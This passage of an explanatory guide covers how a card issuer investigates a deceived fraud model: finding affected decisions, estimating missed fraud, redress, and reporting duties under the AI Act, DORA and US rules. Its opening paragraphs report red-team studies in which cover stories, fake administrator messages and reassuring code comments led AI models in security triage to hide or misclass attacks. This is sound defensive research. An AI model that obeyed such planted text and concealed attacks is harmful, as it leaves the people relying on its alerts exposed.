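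Limiting the model's authority helped considerably. In three further simulations with better detectors and the policy for high-risk alerts, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, 102 of which reached analysts regardless of the model's decision. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Canale tried cover stories on seven attacks and none of them worked, but with so few trials, their true success rate could be as high as 35%. In three new simulations, the model hid four attacks without cover stories.

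Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on artificial logs. Direct orders to ignore its instructions never made it class an attack as harmless. Fake messages from a security administrator worked 68% of the time, which fell to 15% when the researchers labelled each field as untrusted data. A simulator they had built from earlier published results predicted that direct orders would work 92% of the time, so an issuer should be careful about applying any of these rates to a different model.

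Reassuring comments in malicious scripts had less effect on Cloudflare's seven models, on average, than its main result suggests. The models detected 67% of the scripts without added comments, but only 53% when the comments made up less than 1% of the file. However, a few comments make up less than 1% of a file only when the file is fairly large, and the models did badly on large files anyway. Among files of similar size, adding 20 comments changed detection by between −7 and +5 percentage points, and the average effect over all the scripts was close to zero. One model was affected much more, with its detection rate dropping from 90% to 67%.

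More than half of the alerts in Canale's simulation were attacks, whereas in many security teams nearly all alerts are false. Suppose a team gets 1,000 alerts a month, 10 of them attacks, and its model removes 90% of the false alarms but also three of the attacks. Analysts then have 106 alerts to read, including seven attacks. If they only had time to read 106 alerts, choosing them at random would find about one attack, so the model helps a great deal. But if they had time to read all 1,000, the model would make them miss three attacks.

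The simulated attacker also saw every verdict. A real attacker may learn only whether they lose access, although they could practise on the same commercial model first. But the simulation recorded every event and linked it to the right person or device, which real companies rarely manage. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems detected a test team of attackers only once without exceeding the permitted number of false alarms. Even in the simulation, the complete system found only 17% of attacks of kinds that Canale hadn't used to tune it, compared with 88% of attacks of familiar kinds.

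The issuer can get more relevant figures from its own records. It could copy 200 past alerts that investigators confirmed as attacks, add cover stories to the copies, and count how many more of them the model closes than of the originals. If the model closes 30% of the altered copies, chance typically shifts that figure by about 3 percentage points. Running the removal test on 200 harmless alerts would show how often it sends honest customers' alerts to an investigator.

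## Confirming a deception and finding every affected decision

Two weeks into the deception, the card issuer has two warnings. Its chart of blocked payments has raised an alarm, and customers have reported 140 frauds among one week's payments, instead of the usual 70. The model is evidently missing more fraud, but the issuer doesn't yet know why, or which other payments the model wrongly approved.

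### The order of work

A sensible order for the investigation is:

1. Preserve the records.
2. Limit further loss.
3. Test the possible explanations.
4. Find the affected decisions.
5. Correct them.
6. Report to the authorities.

The last step often has to start before the others are finished, because some legal deadlines are counted from when the issuer learns of the incident. Someone should check those deadlines on the first day.

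A hasty repair can destroy evidence, so before changing anything, staff should stop scheduled deletions, pause automatic retraining, and copy the current model, threshold, rules and device database. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files among the changes that can hinder a later investigation.

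Copying the files might take an hour, and each day of the deception costs about $6,700, so the second step should follow at once. The quickest remedy is usually an overlay, a temporary rule on top of the model. In the retraining example, the 1,000 additional frauds resemble 4,000 genuine payments, so a rule that blocked all 5,000 would stop the frauds but raise wrong blocks from 6,000 to 10,000. Asking cardholders to confirm these payments in the bank's app would inconvenience them much less. The issuer should give the rule an expiry date, and its own number in the decision records so staff can later find everyone it affected.

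### Four explanations for one alarm

Missed fraud can increase because of natural drift, a broken data feed, a change of policy or product, or deception. These causes tend to leave different evidence:

| Evidence | Natural drift | Broken data feed | Change of policy or product | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Gradual or seasonal | Sudden, often just after a software release | Starts on the date of the change | Any time, perhaps after trial attempts |
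| Links between the errors | Few | A shared data source | A shared product or customer group | Often shared phones, addresses or accounts |
| Who benefits | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Anyone the new policy favours | A few people who receive the goods or money |
| Independent data | Agree with the inputs | Contradict the inputs, for honest customers too | Agree with the inputs | May contradict the inputs, mainly for harmful payments |
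| Old version of the model | Usually makes the same error | Makes the same error on the stored inputs | Makes the same error if only a rule changed | Usually makes the same error after evasion, but often not after poisoning |

Suppose the issuer's list of recent changes shows only an update to the device database, three days before the rise. A faulty update would misdescribe honest customers' phones as well as thieves', so staff check what share of all payments comes from new devices. It is still 5%, so the update is probably not the cause. The issuer hasn't launched a new product or made complaints easier to file either.

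Of the 140 payments reported as fraud, 70 came from 20 phones, each used with several customers' cards. All 70 gave the cardholder's home as the delivery address, which the model counts as evidence against fraud. But the couriers' records show that somebody redirected 61 of the parcels to five pick-up lockers. These records contradict the addresses the model was given and suggest who benefits.

Staff then run the previous version of the model on the stored features of the 70 payments. It approves 67 of them, so the current version didn't introduce the fault. If the previous version had blocked most of them, the issuer would suspect poisoning or a mistake in the new release. The agreement between versions doesn't completely rule out poisoned training data, because both may have learned from the same false examples.

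Card fraud is always deliberate, so the shared phones prove that a gang exists but not that it caused the rise. The gang may have been trying the same thing for months until a fault in the issuer's system let it through. Staff can check this by comparing the gang's recent payments with its earlier attempts. In February, payments from the same phones were for parcels sent directly to the lockers, and the model blocked four out of five. In March, the gang gave home addresses and redirected the parcels later. The current model still gives the February payments high scores, so the model has not changed, and the gang evaded it by changing its method.

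The strength of such evidence depends on how often it also appears without an attack. Suppose 20 of 100 similar alarms come from a new method of attack, and links this strong appear in 90% of those cases but in only 5% of the others. The links would then appear in 18 attacks and 4 other cases, so an alarm with these links has an 82% chance of being an attack. The issuer shouldn't repeat the calculation with the courier records as if they were independent evidence, because an old gang that got through because of a new fault would produce both the shared phones and the shared lockers.

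### When nobody can establish intent

Some investigations can't establish whether a deception took place. Suppose a partner supplied a batch of training data in which 50 frauds are labelled "genuine". A careless clerk, a software error or a bribed employee could have caused this, and if the partner didn't record who set the labels, further analysis of the payments won't show which. The issuer should then record the cause as unknown, with deception possible, and set a date to review the case.

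Whether the cause was an attack or a fault such as a broken database, the issuer has to stop the loss, find the wrong decisions, correct the labels and compensate people. Intent matters for the police report. It also matters for the repair, because an attacker will look for a way around it. If the issuer can't rule out an attack, limiting the details of the repair to a few staff is an easy precaution. Closing a customer's account requires evidence about that customer.

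### Repeating past decisions

A look-back re-examines past decisions after someone finds a fault, to identify every decision that the fault affected. The issuer repeats the stored decisions with the faulty part replaced:

| Fault | What the issuer replaces | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The model, with one trained on the newly discovered frauds | The stored features |
| Corrupted or broken feed | The false inputs, with verified ones | The model |
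| Poisoning | The model, with one trained without the false examples | The stored features |
| Wrong threshold or rule | The setting | The stored score |

Staff can also search directly for the pattern they have identified, here the 20 phones and five lockers. They should use everything they have learned since the payments, because they are trying to determine whether a payment was fraudulent, not why the model approved it.

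Suppose the rerun and the search select 5,000 of the 991,000 payments the issuer approved in the month of the deception. Phoning the cardholders who made those 5,000 payments costs $25,000 and reveals 900 of the gang's 1,000 frauds. Staff should then repeat the search on earlier months, going back until they reach a month with no more fraud than usual.

The search has missed 100 of the gang's frauds, and the issuer has no list of them. A random sample of all the remaining approvals would help little, because 1,000 calls would find about one fraud, as in any ordinary month. Sampling payments that almost matched the pattern, such as those with a redirected parcel but an unfamiliar phone, works better. If there are 10,000 of these and 500 calls find five frauds, the group contains about 100 frauds, though such an estimate is typically off by about 45. At the usual rate of one fraud per 1,000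 payments, fewer than one sample in 5,000 would contain five or more, so the issuer should widen the search. If the calls had found no fraud, the group could still contain up to about 60.

The calls are necessary because a rerun only flags suspect payments, and most of the 5,000 were genuine. Bank of America skipped this step in 2020, when it was paying unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for several US states and many cardholders reported thefts. According to the *Consent Order* (2022) issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, the bank introduced an automatic fraud filter that rejected a cardholder's claim if it met any one of three indicators. The bank then applied the filter to more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. The CFPB found this abusive, and the bank accepted the order without admitting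 or denying the findings.

### Look-backs at three financial companies

U.S. Bank is an example of failing to act on the results of a sample. The bank capped the number of alerts from its money laundering detection software, partly to save on staff. Investigators tested the caps by examining a sample of cases just below the limit. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), staff concluded in November 2011 that about half of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a report of suspicious activity. The bank kept the caps and, in April 2012, stopped the tests.

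A later look-back concentrated on six-month periods in 2013 and 2014. It led the bank to file 1,528 late reports on $318 million of activity that the alert limits had hidden. Including other failures, the bank filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million. These totals are incomplete because the look-back covered only part of the period when the faults existed.

The best-documented duration of a screening failure comes from Coinbase Europe, the Irish arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, where configuration errors stopped 5 of 21 screening rules from working fully. Between April 2021 and April 2022, 30,442,437 transactions worth about €176 billion passed without proper checks, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025).

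| Stage | Finished | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the last faulty rules | 29 April 2022 | New transactions received the full checks |
| Rescreen the old transactions | 30 August 2022 | 184,790 needed further review |
| Begin the review | May 2023 | No reviews in the previous nine months |
| Review 93% of them | 31 March 2024 | 172,310 reviewed |
| Review the rest | 19 March 2025 | 2,708 reports of suspicious transactions in total, worth over €13 million |

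The company repaired the last two faults within three weeks of finding them, but the look-back took almost three years. Software accounted for only four months of that. The nine-month pause and the review by staff took up most of the rest, so an organisation should plan staffing for a look-back before it starts the search. Five investigators each making 50 calls a day would need 20 working days to check the invented issuer's 5,000 payments.

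This work was necessary even without anyone deceiving Coinbase's system. The company began the look-back on its own initiative, before the Irish regulator knew of the problem.

Regulators can also require a look-back. After TD Bank failed to report large amounts of suspicious activity, it agreed to hire an independent consultant to analyse its past transactions, under a monitor chosen for the case. FinCEN calls this a "SAR lookback", after the suspicious activity reports it should produce. The monitorship lasts four years and also covers the bank's other corrective work, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, so the look-back may take less time.

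### Estimating what remains unfound

The issuer can estimate how many frauds it hasn't found by comparing two independent lists of known frauds that come from people and organisations rather than from the model. The same method is used to estimate a fish population from two catches.

Suppose that 30 days after the payments, customers have reported 1,200 of the frauds that the model missed in the month of the deception. The card network, which handles payments for many banks, has flagged 800 missed frauds, all of which investigators have confirmed. The two lists have 480 frauds in common. The network therefore found 40% of the frauds that customers reported. If it also found 40% of all the others, its 800 frauds are 40% of the total:

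estimated total = 1,200 × 800 ÷ 480 = 2,000

| | Network flagged | Network didn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers reported | 480 | 720 | 1,200 |
| Customers didn't report | 320 | 480 (estimated) | 800 |
| Total | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |

The issuer has found 1,520 different frauds, so about 480 remain undetected. (The overlap is also 480, but only by coincidence.) The estimated total is typically off by about 45 because of chance.

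The reporting curve gives the same total here, because 60% of reports normally arrive within 30 days. If attackers choose customers who report late, the curve gives too low a total, but the two-list method still works. For example, if only 200 of the 1,000 additional frauds produce a complaint within 30 days, customers report 800 frauds in that time and the curve gives a total of 1,333. The network still flags 800 frauds, 320 of which customers also reported, so the two-list estimate is again 800 × 800 ÷ 320 = 2,000.

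The method underestimates the total when a fraud on one list is more likely to be on the other. In the extreme case, the network would flag only payments that the issuer's customers had already reported. All 800 flags would be on both lists, the estimate would be 1,200, and the issuer would conclude that it had found every fraud. A look-back search that staff designed from customers' reports is also a poor second list, because it finds frauds similar to the reported ones.

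Lists can also overlap too much when neither source copies the other. Customers notice large thefts more easily than small ones, and a network may watch large payments more closely too:

| | Customers reported | Network flagged | On both lists | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large payments | 900 | 600 | 540 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Small payments | 300 | 200 | 60 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
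| All payments together | 1,200 | 800 | 600 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

Without the split by size, the issuer would believe that only 200 frauds remained, when the true number is 600. Estimating each group separately removes this error, provided the issuer knows which differences matter and each group is large enough.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the network stops watching a card once its owner has complained, the lists will overlap too little. An overlap of 320 instead of 480 would give an estimate of 3,000. The estimate also rises, to 2,222, if staff miss 48 of the 480 matches because the two lists use different reference numbers.

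Comparing these lists cannot count frauds that could never appear on one of them, such as small payments that the cardholder will never question. To account for those, the issuer needs to audit a random sample of approved payments.

### Repairing labels and customer histories

The issuer should repair its stored data before it retrains the model. After 30 days, its system has labelled all undisputed payments genuine, including the 320 frauds that only the network found, so staff should relabel those 320 as fraud. A high look-back score doesn't prove fraud, so if the cardholder doesn't answer the phone, the issuer should leave that payment out of the training data until someone finds out whether it was fraudulent.

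The frauds have also changed the customers' histories, so correcting the labels isn't enough. The database now counts the thieves' phones as devices the victims have used before, so a thief who returns with the same phone would look safer. Staff should remove the fraudulent payments from every feature that describes a customer's normal behaviour. They should also exclude the affected month from the monitors' reference period, or the issuer will treat a doubled rate of missed fraud as normal.

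### Redress for people wrongly blocked

Some deceptions make a model refuse honest customers, and so can a hurried response to any deception. Between September 2020 and June 2021, Bank of America relied solely on its fraud filter to reject the claims of more than 100,000 cardholders. For most of that time it also froze their accounts. Tens of thousands of the rejections in California alone were wrong, according to the CFPB. People went without their benefits for weeks or months, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

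The correction process made this worse. Until March 2021, the bank generally told Californians with frozen accounts to verify their identity with the state's employment agency, which was answering and resolving only 1% of its calls in August 2020. An appeals process should therefore have enough staff before the issuer switches on an emergency rule.

The settlement required the bank to repay the money it had wrongly denied and pay each affected person a lump sum for the harm caused by going without access. People who had lost more could also ask for an individual review, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*.

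The invented issuer can use the number of its temporary rule to list everyone whose payment it refused under that rule. For each honest customer, it should lift any remaining block, refund fees caused by the refusal and remove the card or phone from its lists of suspects. If it has shared the suspicion with other companies, it has to correct those records too. It should also refund the victims the look-back identifies, without waiting for them to complain.

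### Duties to report

The three sets of rules below have different deadlines, and their clocks start at different moments:

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days |
| The same, after a death | The same | The same | 10 days |
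| The same, for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The same | The same | 2 days |
| DORA, initial notification | A financial firm in the EU | The firm classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| DORA, intermediate report | The same | The firm submits the initial notification | 72 hours |
| DORA, final report | The same | The firm submits its latest intermediate report | One month |
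| US bank incident rule | A bank | The bank determines that a notifiable incident has occurred | 36 hours |

The AI Act's deadlines are outer limits. According to *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused, or probably caused, the harm. It may send an incomplete report first. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so a provider that immediately retrains a deceived model could break the law. The European Commission's draft gives deployers 24 hours to inform the provider. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over its duties.

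A card-fraud model is outside these rules because it isn't high-risk. Even for a high-risk system, few deceptions would count as serious incidents. The draft lists misclassification as an example of an incident or malfunction, but reporting also requires serious harm, such as a death or a large-scale violation of fundamental rights. An attack that poisoned a benefits model to flag people from one region might qualify. Money lost to fraud is less likely to qualify, because the draft's test for serious harm to property mainly covers damage that makes something unusable. Under Article 73, financial firms that already report under equivalent EU rules would have to report only violations of fundamental rights.

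Like the logging duties, the duty to report starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. For AI in regulated products such as toys, it starts on 2 August 2028. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft.

DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, already applies to financial firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets its reporting deadlines, and a separate regulation defines which incidents are major. If a firm needs more than 24 hours to classify an incident, it must send the first notification within four hours of deciding that the incident is major. That notification describes the incident and how the firm discovered it, the intermediate report covers the attackers' techniques, and only the final report has to give the root causes.

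The US regulation *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2021) covers accidental failures as well as attacks, so a bank can't wait to notify its regulator until it has proved intent. Notification is required only if the incident actually harms an information system or its data and also disrupts service to a material share of the bank's customers, threatens a material loss in one of its businesses or endangers the country's financial stability. An extra $200,000 a month in card fraud probably wouldn't qualify at a large bank, but a faulty emergency rule that stopped a tenth of its customers from paying might qualify.

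The 36 hours start only when the bank reaches its own conclusion, which could tempt it to delay. Coinbase Europe's experience, under different rules, suggests that delaying is risky. Senior managers knew of the screening failure in May 2023, but the company didn't notify the Central Bank of Ireland until 21 November. The regulator treated the delay as an aggravating factor in the case, which ended with an agreed penalty of €21.5 million. An issuer should record when each manager learned of a problem and why the company did or didn't classify it as reportable.

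Suppose the invented issuer is in the EU, learns of the deception at 9:00 on a Monday and classifies it as major at 15:00. Its first notification is due by 19:00 that day. If it uses all the time allowed, the intermediate report is due at 19:00 on Thursday and the final report a month later. The issuer has to state its costs and losses in the final report, but customers may take 120 days to report the last frauds, so it will have to estimate part of the figure.
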